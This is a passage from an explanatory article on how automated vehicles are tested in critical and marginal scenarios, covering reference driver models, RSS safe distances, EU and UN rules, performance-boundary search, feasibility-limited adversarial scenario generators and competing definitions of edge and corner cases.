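In the example cut-in, the model starts braking when the TTC reaches 2 seconds and the gap is 20 m. It needs 9.5 m to match the other car's speed, so it avoids the crash with about 10 m to spare.

For tighter cut-ins, the result depends on how fast the other car moves sideways, because the reaction time starts when that car leaves its normal wandering zone. The table uses the example's closing speed of 10 m/s and assumes that the other car is 1.8 m wide, starts in the centre of a 3.5 m lane and moves across at a steady speed.

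| Sideways speed | Model 1 starts braking | Shortest TTC at lane entry at which it avoids a crash | Limit in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 s before lane entry | 0.55 s | 1.18 s |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.38 s after | 1.32 s | 1.18 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.63 s after | 1.58 s | 1.18 s |

The reference driver can avoid crashes that the formula doesn't require the system to avoid if the other car drifts over slowly. When the car moves over quickly, the formula requires more of the system than the reference driver could achieve. Regulation 157 therefore contains two limits on what counts as preventable, and a cut-in with a TTC of 1.25 seconds can be preventable under one and not the other.

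### A driver who anticipates

In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) objected that the driver models in the original regulation either did nothing or braked fully, whereas a defensive driver slows down gently and early to avoid emergencies. Their alternative, the *fuzzy safety model*, is now "Performance model 2" in the regulation.

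The model first checks whether the other car is ahead, slower and moving sideways towards the ego vehicle, and whether it would reach the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle had passed. If so, the model calculates two numbers between 0 and 1. The proactive number measures how far the gap falls short of what a defensive driver would keep in case the other car brakes hard. The critical number measures how close the cars are to colliding if the other car holds its speed. Both are "fuzzy" because they rise gradually as the gap shrinks from a safe to an unsafe distance, instead of jumping at a threshold.

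While the critical number is zero, braking rises in proportion to the proactive number, up to a comfortable 4 m/s², so a proactive number of 0.5 gives braking of 2 m/s². Once the critical number is above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s².

When the car in the example enters the lane, the model assumes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, during which the gap would shrink by 7.5 m. Matching speeds at 4 m/s² would take another 12.5 m. The total of 20 m is less than the 25 m gap, so the critical number is zero. But the gap is far too short for the ego vehicle to stop safely if the other car brakes hard, so the proactive number is 1. The model therefore calls for a deceleration of 4 m/s² at that instant, twice what the cut-in requires. Performance model 1 would not brake yet, because the TTC has not fallen to 2 seconds.

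### Safe distances and responsibility

A reference driver shows whether somebody could have avoided a crash, but not who caused the danger. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of rules for determining responsibility, called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

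RSS defines a safe following distance by a worst case. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes at a modest rate that it can be relied on to achieve. The distance that still prevents a collision is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind, u the speed of the car ahead, ρ the response time, a the acceleration during that time, b the braking of the car behind and B the braking of the car ahead.

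The calculation assumes a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² by the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² by the car ahead. For the example cut-in, d = 15 + 0.4 + 124 − 25 = 114 m, while the actual gap is 25 m.

The gap is unsafe under RSS, but a crash is not inevitable. If the other car holds its speed and the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² after half a second, the gap shrinks by 17.5 m and 7.5 m remains. If the ego vehicle responds properly and a crash still happens, the driver who cut in is responsible under RSS for creating the unsafe gap. A crash can therefore be someone else's fault even if a reference driver could have prevented it, so a system could pass a test based on blame but fail one based on preventability.

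The safe distance is very sensitive to its parameters. If the ego vehicle can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls from 114 m to 52 m. With the original values and both cars travelling at 30 m/s, RSS requires 83 m, or a headway of 2.8 seconds, which is more than many drivers keep on a busy motorway. A developer who counted every violation as a critical scenario would therefore classify a great deal of ordinary traffic as critical.

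### An unimpaired driver who never looks away

Waymo uses a reference model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), which represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. No real person drives like that all the time, so the model sets a higher standard than the average driver meets.

NIEON's reaction time varies with the situation. Its designers reasoned that drivers expect other road users to behave in certain ways and respond once they have seen enough evidence that an expectation was wrong. Drivers see that evidence almost at once when a car swerves across the lane marking, but only gradually when it drifts across. Performance model 1 takes 1.15 seconds to respond in both cases.

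In 2022 Waymo reported simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes in which it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, either with NIEON, a demanding model of a human driver, or with its own automated system. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's system avoided 75%, so in at least one crash in eight the system avoided a collision that NIEON did not. Waymo designed both the benchmark and the system, and the simulations covered only a small set of crashes, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about other developers' vehicles. The results do show that a crash can be unpreventable by a demanding human standard and still be avoidable.

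### The models against real drivers

Mattas and colleagues ran four models on the same traffic: the two then in Regulation 157, RSS, and their own fuzzy safety model. They found that anticipation greatly reduces the number of unpreventable scenarios and that the fuzzy model classified real traffic best. Because of these results, the regulation's drafters included the fuzzy model in the proposed amendment.

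The drone recordings of German motorways showed mostly routine driving. Such data can help identify a reference driver model that would crash where people did not. They are less useful for identifying one that is too cautious, since a model that braked at every hint of movement would also avoid every crash.

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) used near-crashes from SHRP 2, a large American study of everyday driving. In each one, a slower car had moved abruptly into the lane and the driver behind had braked to avoid it. Researchers on an earlier project had selected 51 usable events from the first 209 they reviewed. Olleja and colleagues dropped 13 of these, mostly because the video was too poor to reconstruct the other car's path, leaving 38.

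For each event, they removed the human driver's reaction, starting when deceleration reached 0.2 m/s², and let the car continue at constant speed. Either of the two UN models could then take over and brake when its rules required. The other car followed its recorded path whatever the model did.

Performance model 1 generally braked later than the human drivers had and crashed in three of the 38 events. The fuzzy model generally braked much earlier than the drivers had. Olleja and colleagues conclude that performance model 1 does not behave like the competent and careful driver it is meant to represent, and that the fuzzy model seems overly careful.

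The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because drivers who failed in similar cut-ins would appear in the data as crashes, not near-crashes. But only three of the 685 events that originally matched the search were crashes, so this selection probably did not distort the result much. A larger limitation is that the earlier project left out distracted drivers, curved roads and drivers who steered away instead of braking. Neither model can steer, so both may label a cut-in unpreventable when a person would have escaped by changing lanes.

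Olleja and colleagues suggest that the fuzzy model may be too sensitive to small sideways movements, and the model's first check makes this plausible. Suppose a car 100 m ahead in the next lane drifts towards the ego vehicle's lane at 0.2 m/s, and the sideways gap between the two vehicles' paths is 1.7 m. The car would reach the ego vehicle's path in 8.5 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the ego vehicle needs at least 10 seconds to pass the car, so the check identifies a possible conflict, even though the car may only be wandering within its lane.

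A reference driver that brakes too late makes the approval standard too lax. If an authority relied on Performance model 1, it would class those three near-crashes as unpreventable and excuse a system that crashed in all of them, even though ordinary American drivers avoided a crash each time. A reference driver that brakes early makes the standard stricter, but a system does not have to copy its caution. Mattas and colleagues argue that safety requirements should set the performance of an automated vehicle without dictating how it operates. A system that reacts in a fraction of a second can brake later than the fuzzy model and still avoid the same crashes. It would have to be as cautious as the model only where a crash cannot be avoided without braking early.

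The fuzzy model's fault therefore seems the less harmful of the two for deciding which crashes are preventable. It would be serious in a model meant to show how people actually drive, such as one that controls the surrounding traffic in a simulator.

### Foreseeable, critical and failure scenarios in the rules

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" combines two tests that can give different results. A scenario is foreseeable if it can be expected to occur, and preventable if a competent and careful driver would avoid the crash. ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for scenario-based safety evaluation of automated driving, is based on the same two tests. A car cutting in with 3 m to spare is foreseeable on any busy motorway, but the resulting crash may be unpreventable. A sofa falling from a bridge 200 m ahead is hard to foresee but easy to avoid. A developer is fully accountable only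 for crashes that meet both tests, so an authority can relax the requirement by choosing a less capable reference driver or by accepting a shorter list of foreseeable events.

The European Union classifies scenarios differently in its rules for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) distinguishes three categories:

- *Nominal* scenarios are reasonably foreseeable, non-critical interactions that the system handles in normal operation.
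- *Critical* scenarios relate to edge cases, such as unexpected conditions with "an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", and to shortcomings in how the system operates, such as low sun that dazzles a camera. They lead to emergency operation.
- *Failure* scenarios involve a fault in the system or the vehicle.

This definition of "critical" combines rarity, the particular system's weaknesses and the system's reaction, which makes cut-ins hard to classify. The regulation lists cut-ins among the events manufacturers should use to build nominal scenarios, with yielding and slowing down as suitable responses. It also sets limits for cut-ins under the heading of emergency manoeuvres in critical scenarios. The example cut-in could belong to either category, depending on whether 2 m/s² of braking is routine for the system.

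The limits follow the same pattern as those of Regulation 157, with different numbers. For a car whose passengers wear seat belts, the Commission assumes braking of 6 m/s² and a shorter delay, equivalent to 0.25 seconds, so the example's limit is 1.08 seconds. For a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers, it assumes only 2.4 m/s² in a cut-in, because harder braking could throw them over. The limit for the same closing speed is then 2.24 seconds. If the car entered at 2 seconds instead of 2.5, a robotaxi would have to avoid the crash, but a shuttle bus full of standing passengers would have no such firm duty, even though the people outside the vehicle face the same danger in both cases.

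Manufacturers may depart from these parameters if they document their own assumptions, show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk and support the assumptions with data from vehicles in service.

### UN Regulation 185

The global rules for driverless systems approved in June 2026 consist of UN Regulation 185 and a companion, Global Technical Regulation 26. UN News reports that automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. Regulation 185 is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. In a legal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the underlying treaty six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

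The new rules depend less on fixed formulas than Regulation 157 does. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers therefore have more room to choose and defend a reference driver, and the approval authority has to judge whether that driver is competent.

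In these rules, "critical" also has two meanings. A critical *situation* is one of the conditions in which the system has to perform, alongside nominal and failure situations. A critical *occurrence* is an event that a manufacturer has to report once its vehicles are on the road. Collisions are already reportable as critical occurrences, according to the rationale for a proposal described by GlobalAutoRegs. Because this definition is based on the outcome, it can include a collision that no driver could have prevented.

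Regulators have argued over what such a collision implies. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* records a proposal to stop listing "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the system's requirements. The reason given is that other road users cause some collisions and that some are unavoidable, as when a person suddenly appears in the vehicle's path. Manufacturers would still report these crashes, but doing so would not be an admission that the system had broken a requirement. It seems right to separate the two, because an authority that received only the crashes a manufacturer considered preventable could not check that judgement.

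The numerical thresholds for critical occurrences could still change. GlobalAutoRegs reports that draft guidance from May 2026 includes threshold definitions in its reporting templates, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) schedules a later version for possible adoption in March 2027.

The European Commission is testing measures that could support monitoring. Its October 2026 analysis, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covered 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP 2. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving and time to collision (TTC) scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores reflect how well each measure ranks events across all possible cut-offs, so regulators would still have to choose a cut-off.

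### Whether to test crashes that no driver could avoid

The main argument for leaving unpreventable scenarios out of tests is fairness. If a car swerves into the lane 2 m ahead at a closing speed of 20 m/s, the ego vehicle has a tenth of a second before impact. Every vehicle would crash, so the result does not separate good systems from bad ones. A developer judged on such crashes would be held responsible for other people's recklessness, and might make its vehicles so cautious that they obstruct traffic. Simulating these crashes also takes time that engineers could spend on preventable ones.

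This argument holds for crashes that are physically unavoidable, but it is much weaker for those that only a human driver would fail to avoid. UNECE itself notes in Regulation 157 that an automated system may be able to prevent some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards. At the example's closing speed, a vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² with no delay can avoid a crash if the TTC is at least 0.63 seconds, while performance model 1 needs 1.32 seconds when the other car moves across at 1 m/s. Faster reactions could save lives in cut-ins between these two values, but a test set limited to scenarios preventable by human standards would contain none of them. Developers would then have no incentive to improve their systems' performance in these cut-ins, and regulators would have no record of which systems had improved.

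A system can behave well or badly even when a collision is certain. Regulation 157 forbids the system to switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy when conditions fall outside its stated limits, and testers can check this only by running such cases. The European Commission goes further for pedestrians and cyclists who emerge from behind an obstruction. It requires the vehicle to cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h but not to avoid the collision, so a vehicle can pass or fail even when the crash is unavoidable. For a car travelling at 50 km/h, a cut of 20 km/h removes 64% of the kinetic energy.

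It is also hard to decide when the scenario begins. A reference driver usually inherits the ego vehicle's speed and position at the start of the conflict, so the simulation shows only whether braking from there would have been enough. Suppose a child steps out from between parked cars 8 m ahead. With braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.25 seconds, a vehicle needs 20 m to stop from 50 km/h and about 8 m from 30 km/h. If the simulation starts when the child appears, the crash counts as unpreventable for a car travelling at 50 km/h, even though the car could just have avoided it by slowing to 30 km/h for the parked cars.

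The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removes the usual cut-in limit on responsibility for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The vehicle must avoid *all* collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or lie in its direction of travel, and may not exceed 30 km/h. A manufacturer can meet this requirement only by choosing a speed low enough for the vehicle to stop before hitting anyone who comes into view. On the assumptions above, if someone could appear 3 m ahead, the vehicle would have to keep to about 17 km/h. On a motorway, a car can cut in with almost no gap at any speed, so the same requirement would bring traffic almost to a standstill. Some limit on responsibility therefore has to remain there.

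It is better to keep unpreventable scenarios in the test set and change what counts as a pass. Testers can require avoidance where the reference driver would succeed, and score impact speed and injury risk where it would not. They can also start the simulation early enough to include the approach. Total crash rates should include every crash, preventable or not. The Commission suggests an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which for a thousand vehicles running ten hours a day means about one death every 2.7 years. It derives that figure from existing accident data, which were not limited to accidents that a careful driver would have prevented.

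## Marginal as close to the boundary between success and failure

With a reference driver, engineers decide in advance which crashes a vehicle has to avoid. When they are looking for a system's weaknesses, they often search instead for the point where it starts to fail. In the example cut-in, as the gap shrinks from 25 m, it reaches a value at which the ego vehicle no longer avoids the crash. Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, call the surface that separates safe outcomes from crashes in the space of scenario parameters the *performance boundary*. A scenario is *marginal* in the boundary sense if it lies so close to such a surface that a small change in its parameters switches the outcome between safe and crash.

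If f(x) is the outcome of the scenario with parameters x, then x is marginal within a tolerance δ when

some x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ δ has f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Engineers choose both the tolerance and how to measure distance. There is no natural way to equate a change of one kilometre per hour with a change of one degree, so a scenario can become more or less marginal when an engineer changes the units.

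Marginal crashes can be mild or severe. If the ego vehicle reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it needs a gap of 13.3 m in the cut-in to avoid a collision. If the other car enters at 13 m, the ego vehicle hits it at only 2 m/s. At a crossing, if a car arrives a few tenths of a second earlier, a clean miss can become a side impact at full speed.

### Physics, the system and the rules

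The cut-in has several boundaries, so "marginal" means little until an engineer specifies which one. The table assumes that the car ahead holds its speed, except in the last row, which allows for full braking.

| Boundary | What changes there | Gap in the example cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Below it, no vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² can avoid the crash | 6.25 m |
| System | Below it, this particular ego vehicle crashes | 13.3 m |
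| Rule: UN Regulation 157 | Above it, the system has a firm duty to avoid the crash | 11.8 m |
| Rule: RSS | Below it, the gap is unsafe and the driver who cut in is responsible | 114 m |

A cut-in at 12 m is close to the regulation's limit and almost twice the physical minimum, and this vehicle crashes. The developer can learn most from cut-ins between 6.25 m and 13.3 m, where this vehicle crashes but a better one would not. An approval authority has a firm case against the system only between 11.8 m and 13.3 m. The RSS line doesn't separate crashes from safe outcomes.

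### Locating the boundary

When only one parameter varies, the boundary is easy to find. An engineer runs the cut-in at the middle of the parameter's range, keeps the half that must contain the boundary, and repeats. Eight runs narrow a 25 m range to about 10 cm. When several parameters vary, the boundary is a surface, and engineers need a way to infer its shape from scattered runs.

Batsch and colleagues used *Gaussian process classification*, a statistical method that predicts the outcome of untested scenarios from tested ones. It assumes that scenarios with similar parameters tend to end alike. The similarity of two scenarios a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where the length ℓ comes from fitting the model to the data. The model gives a collision probability for every point in the parameter space, and the estimated boundary is where that probability is one half.

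In one simulation study, the ego vehicle approached the end of a traffic jam in a bend with a radius of 50 m. The study varied three parameters: the ego vehicle's speed (40 to 70 km/h), the speed of the last car in the jam (5 to 20 km/h) and the width of the ego vehicle's radar beam (10 to 25 degrees). Two runs with similar parameters had opposite outcomes. The ego vehicle crashed at 47.3 km/h, behind a car doing 15.8 km/h and with a beam 11.4 degrees wide. It did not crash at 47.0 km/h, behind a car doing 15.3 km/h and with a beam 13.3 degrees wide. The closing speeds are almost identical, so the beam width probably made the difference. If both cars are already in the bend, the narrower beam detects the car ahead at about 10 m and the wider one at nearly 12 m.

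The accuracy figures from 100 runs are weak evidence. The classifier was trained on 90 runs and tested on the other ten. It predicted all ten correctly when the scenarios were sampled at random, and nine when they were spread evenly over the ranges. A classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time would still get ten out of ten about once in 18 attempts. The boundaries estimated from the two kinds of sample also moved closer together with more data, which is better evidence. The largest distance between them fell from 4.5 with 100 runs to 1.25 with 1,000, in units that mix kilometres per hour with degrees.

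The method needs about a thousand times as much computation for ten times as many runs. Batsch and colleagues proposed concentrating new runs near the estimated boundary. Later generators train the surrounding traffic to push the ego vehicle towards the boundary, without mapping it.

### Scenarios that are solvable but defeat the system

Traffic trained only to cause crashes will cause unavoidable ones, so the training needs a limit. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, take it from the states in which the ego vehicle can still escape. Let h be −1 while every other vehicle is farther away than a set distance, and positive otherwise. The value of a state s is

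V(s) = the minimum, over all ways of driving, of the maximum of h from now on.

If V(s) is zero or less, at least one way of driving lets the ego vehicle avoid a collision. These states form the *largest feasible region*. Training rewards the attacking car for aggression while the ego vehicle is inside the region and will still be there at the next step. Otherwise, training favours actions that reduce the danger. In simulation, this method produced more near-misses than ordinary traffic and far fewer unavoidable collisions than attacks without the limit.

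Chen and colleagues define this region using a minimum over every possible way of driving, so the definition is not tied to the controller under test, although *ScenePilot* criticises it as if it were. They estimate the minimum from logs of several driving programs because one fixed program would reveal only part of the region. The estimate still depends on which programs were logged. If none of them ever swerved hard, it may exclude states that only a hard swerve could rescue.

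*ScenePilot* calculates the physical limit from formulas instead. It starts from the RSS safe distances, removes the reaction time and assumes that both vehicles brake as hard as they can. It then works out what share of the required distance is missing along the road (x) and sideways (y), after allowing for the room that a swerve could create before impact. The feasibility score is

σ = 1 − √(x² + y²).

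A car in the next lane may be far too close lengthwise (x = 0.6) but have all the sideways room it needs, which gives a score of σ = 0.4. When x = 0.8 and y = 0.6, the score is exactly zero, the supposed physical limit. Below zero, the generator treats the collision as unavoidable.

The "physical" limit depends heavily on its settings. In the experiments, the ego vehicle could brake at no more than 3.0 m/s², which is gentler than the 3.4 m/s² that US road designers treat as comfortable. At that rate, the smallest gap in the example cut-in is 16.7 m rather than 6.25 m. This helps avoid impossible tests, but it also excludes many hard scenarios in which a car with ordinary brakes could avoid a crash. An impossible scenario can still be scored as avoidable, because the score covers only two vehicles and a swerve may lead into a third.

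A second score, Φ, estimates how likely the tested system is to crash. A small neural network learns it during simulation from the rule

Φ(now) = expected value of [1 if there is a collision now + 0.95 × Φ(next step)].

Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so a collision that is certain to happen in one second gives a risk of about 0.6. The generator maximises risk while keeping feasibility above a margin ε. Whenever feasibility falls below ε at a step, or is about to, training aims to restore it instead of maximising risk. This leaves a range of scenarios that are solvable in principle but in which the system still fails, like the cut-ins between 6.25 m and 13.3 m.

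Failures became less common farther from the physical limit. In the reported training runs, the collision rate was 37.6% with ε between 0 and 0.1, 10.7% between 0.2 and 0.3, and zero at 0.35. These results are good support for searching near the limit, at least for the driver used in training.

### What the experiments on the band found

The tests used *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark with eight types of pre-crash scenario and ten routes for each. Its standard drivers are simple programs trained by reinforcement learning. They receive only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the speed, the rate of turn and whether there is a vehicle in front.

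*ScenePilot* reports an average collision rate of 89.3% with three of these drivers, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the strongest rival generator. Both rates count only selected scenarios. For each route, *ScenePilot* trained the generator for 3,000 episodes and kept the ten most dangerous scenarios.

Better drivers crashed much less often. The researchers generated 100 left turns across traffic using the simulator's built-in autopilot, then replayed them with seven drivers. The autopilot crashed in 11% of the turns and two planners trained end to end crashed in 15% and 16%, while the three simple drivers crashed in between 57% and 88%.

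The method worked better with both scores than with either alone. In scenarios where another car runs a red light, the collision rate was 93% with both scores, 75% with the physical score alone and 37% with the risk score alone. The researchers also divided the plane of risk and feasibility into 1,600 cells and counted those that contained solvable moments from runs with crashes. Using both scores filled 21% of the cells, compared with 8% and 10% for the single scores. Some of the remaining cells may be impossible to reach.

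Retraining one driver on the generated scenarios cut its collision rate on held-out routes from 85.4% to 7.2%, compared with 13.4% after training on ChatScene's scenarios. On lane changes, the rate was 12.5% after training on the generated scenarios and 55% after training on ChatScene's, but ChatScene's scenarios produced the better driver for both types of obstacle. The overall drop suggests that most of the test crashes were avoidable, which a formula for σ cannot establish on its own. The driver's overall score, which includes route completion, also rose, which suggests that it did not avoid collisions simply by stopping short of the conflict.

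### The hardest tests that can still be passed

Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) that testers should use the most critical cases in which the vehicle can still drive safely. Harder cases cause *false rejection*, where a sound system fails an impossible test. They cite an analysis of 192 accidents produced by one test generator, 151 of which were attributed to the other vehicles. Easier cases cause *false acceptance*, where a system passes by luck.

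One approach orders tests by which responses are safe. A test is more critical than another if every response that is safe in the first is also safe in the second. The hardest fair test is the most critical one in which the vehicle can still go ahead safely.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 14 m from a merge at 5 m/s and has to give way to a car arriving at the speed limit of 15 m/s. If the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches the merge after 2 seconds, travelling at 9 m/s. The other car must therefore start at least 30 m from the merge. If there is a stationary car beyond the merge, the ego vehicle also needs 9 m of clear road there to stop, braking at 4.5 m/s². The hardest fair test uses exactly those distances. If the other car starts closer than 30 m, the ego vehicle should wait. If it starts more than 42 m away, the ego vehicle can merge ahead of it without changing speed, so passing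 the test is no evidence of good judgement.

If the system is *rational*, meaning that passing a hard test implies passing every easier one, a few tests at the boundary can replace tests across the whole region of easier scenarios. Li and colleagues checked this on eight openly available autopilots, four built from separate modules and four end-to-end AI systems, using merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection.

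Most failures lay near the boundary, where an autopilot went ahead when it should have waited. Seven of the eight autopilots did this in 47.5% to 71.5% of tests at intersections with yield signs. But five of the eight, including all four AI systems, also passed a hard test and then crashed in an easier one. These failures made up 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the scenario types where they occurred. Apollo, Baidu's autopilot, also waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of merges.

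None of the eight was fully *determinate* either, since each could fail when restarted from a state along the path of a manoeuvre it had completed successfully. The CARLA simulator's autopilot, for example, crossed an intersection safely after starting 11.05 m from the conflict point at 5 m/s. The testers then started it 2.7 m further on, at the 6.3 m/s it had reached there, with the other car where it had been at that moment. This time the autopilot accelerated less and crashed. Whether that scenario counts as a success therefore depends on when the recording starts.

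These results are evidence against relying on boundary tests alone, and against the smooth boundary that bisection and Gaussian processes assume. A failure rate of a few percent in easy cases is much lower than 71.5%, but easy cases could be far more common on the road. Boundary tests are still an efficient way to find errors of judgement, as long as testers also sample the easier region. Testers also need cases in which other road users break the traffic rules. Li and colleagues assume that other road users obey them, so their tests exclude a driver who runs a stop sign, even when the ego vehicle has room to brake.

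### New software and different simulators

A boundary specific to one system moves when that system changes. The retrained driver above shows by how much. Small design changes also changed which scenarios were worst for Hauer and colleagues' lane-change variants. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger system, Apollo's planning software. They ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 root causes. After they patched four of the causes, the problems they had caused disappeared.

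Developers have to repeat the search after a software update, because scenarios that exposed faults in the old version do not show where the new one begins to fail. This takes substantial time but is feasible in simulation. *ScenePilot* needed about 15 hours of training per scenario type on two graphics cards, or about five days for all eight types. The physical boundary stays the same after such an update, but it moves if the tyres wear or the load gets heavier.

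Changing the simulator can matter as much. In *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, Ali converted 32,580 test roads from one simulator, BeamNG, for use in another, Udacity. The task was to stay in the lane, and the road geometry was identical. The pass rate was 61% in BeamNG and 98% in Udacity, so between 37% and 41% of the roads must have had different outcomes in the two simulators.

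The two sets of runs also used different drivers, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the simulator alone. The BeamNG runs used a built-in controller that has information about the road ahead, and the Udacity runs used DAVE-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. BeamNG also models tyres and vehicle bodies in more detail, which makes cars harder to control, and the two sets of runs may have used different limits for leaving the lane. In a second experiment, Ali kept the Udacity simulator and compared two neural networks. On average, the other network also failed on 42% of the roads where DAVE-2 failed, and DAVE-2 also failed on 38% of the roads where the other network failed. Changing only the driver can therefore change many labels. Neither experiment changed only the simulator, so its effect on its own is unknown.

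Marginal scenarios are the most sensitive to simulator error, because by definition a small change reverses their outcome. If a simulator overstates the available braking by 5%, using 8.4 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², the simulated physical boundary of the example cut-in moves from 6.25 m to 5.95 m. A crash after a cut-in at 6.1 m is then avoidable in the simulator but certain on the road, while the cut-in at 25 m keeps its label. Batsch and colleagues assumed their simulator was accurate for the purpose of the study and said that physical tests have to follow. Track testing should start with the scenarios nearest the boundary.

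## Marginal as rare and risky

Some researchers use "marginal" for scenarios that are both rare and risky. This differs from the performance-boundary sense, because a cut-in can lie right on the boundary and still happen every day. These researchers are usually looking for *edge cases* or *corner cases*, two terms that engineers use often and define in conflicting ways.

### Edge cases and corner cases

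In informal industry usage, an edge case is something rare and unexpected. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gives the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball (Tech Brew, 2026). A camera system might misread the ball, but the ball isn't dangerous in itself.

Technical definitions usually distinguish edge cases from corner cases by the number of conditions involved. *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021), a page of notes from a European workshop, collects several of these definitions. In DIN SAE SPEC 91381, a 2019 specification of testing terms, an edge case is a scenario in which an extreme value, or the mere presence of something, challenges the system. A corner case combines values that the system could handle separately but that together form a rare condition that challenges it. Very dense fog could be an edge case,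 and light rain on a sharp bend in heavy traffic could be a corner case.

The standards body BSI began with similar wording in January 2020 and changed it five months later. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) now requires only one "rare but plausible" parameter value, and BSI's *Corner case* (2020) requires a rare but plausible combination of values. Neither definition mentions the system any more, so a scenario can qualify even if every vehicle handles it easily. The two entries don't quite match, because a note in the edge-case entry describes a corner case as a combination of values that are each rare, which would exclude the rain, the bend and the traffic.

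Safe Autonomy's *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019), a page of excerpts from a paper by Koopman, Kane and Black, defines an edge case more practically, as a rare situation that still needs "specific design attention". "Rare" is relative, and usually describes situations that occur often enough to cause problems for a full-sized fleet but too seldom for engineers to have noticed them during design. A corner case is a combination of normal operating conditions, such as an icy road, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. It is an edge case only if the combination is rare and affects the system in a new way.

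In *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) found no unified definition of an edge case in the literature and adopted one that includes novelty as well as rarity. Electric scooters could count as an edge case when they first appear in a city, even if they are common a month later. The paper also distinguishes edge cases from anomalies, since a strange object far from the road is anomalous but poses no difficulty for the vehicle.

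People use the terms even more loosely than this. A project manager at Porsche Engineering calls an unusual vehicle transport on the road a "classic corner case", though under BSI's definition a single rare sight like this would be an edge case. For their review, *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) searched for papers using "corner case", "edge case" and "dangerous scenario" as synonyms. The European project ARCADE (2021) concluded from its workshop that work on standardising the terms had to continue.

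Whether a scenario must be dangerous as well as rare matters much more than whether it is called an "edge" or a "corner" case. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) counts data as corner cases if they are infrequent *or* critical, while other papers require both. Suppose 1% of scenarios are rare, 1% are critical, and the two properties are independent. Then 1.99% of scenarios are rare or critical and 0.01% are both, so the first definition gives a test set about 200 times larger.

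### Rare on the road or rare in the training data

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman now counts anything that the training data omit or under-represent as an edge case, even if it is common where the vehicle drives. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Yellow raincoats are unremarkable to human drivers, but the system's training had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones.

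Some gaps of this kind involve only ordinary objects. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the vehicle should wait until the worker turns it round. Training data may contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs but too few examples of this difference.

Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, calls people's own sense of what is rare "irrelevant". The slides include an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, in which a remote assistant in Michigan had to say whether the vehicle ahead of a robotaxi was a school bus with active signals. The assistant said no, and the robotaxi drove past the stopped bus.

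The table applies four of the definitions to the same cases.

| Case | One rare value | Rare combination | Under-represented in training | Rare and risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disco ball on the pavement | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| Ice, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the road | No | Yes | Depends on the data | Yes, if a collision is close |
| A yellow raincoat, for a system trained only in fine weather | No | No | Yes | No |
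| Hard braking in a motorway queue | No | No | Not if the data include motorways | No |

The training-data definition lets a developer look for gaps before any failure occurs, by comparing the training data with the operational design domain. An outside tester who cannot see the data cannot apply the definition. Koopman also holds that any mistake by an automated vehicle, unless caused by an equipment defect, shows that it met an edge case. This makes the definition circular, because no such mistake could then count as a failure in a situation the training data represented well. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. A fault that persists after training on extra examples may not have been caused by a shortage of them.

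### A score for marginality

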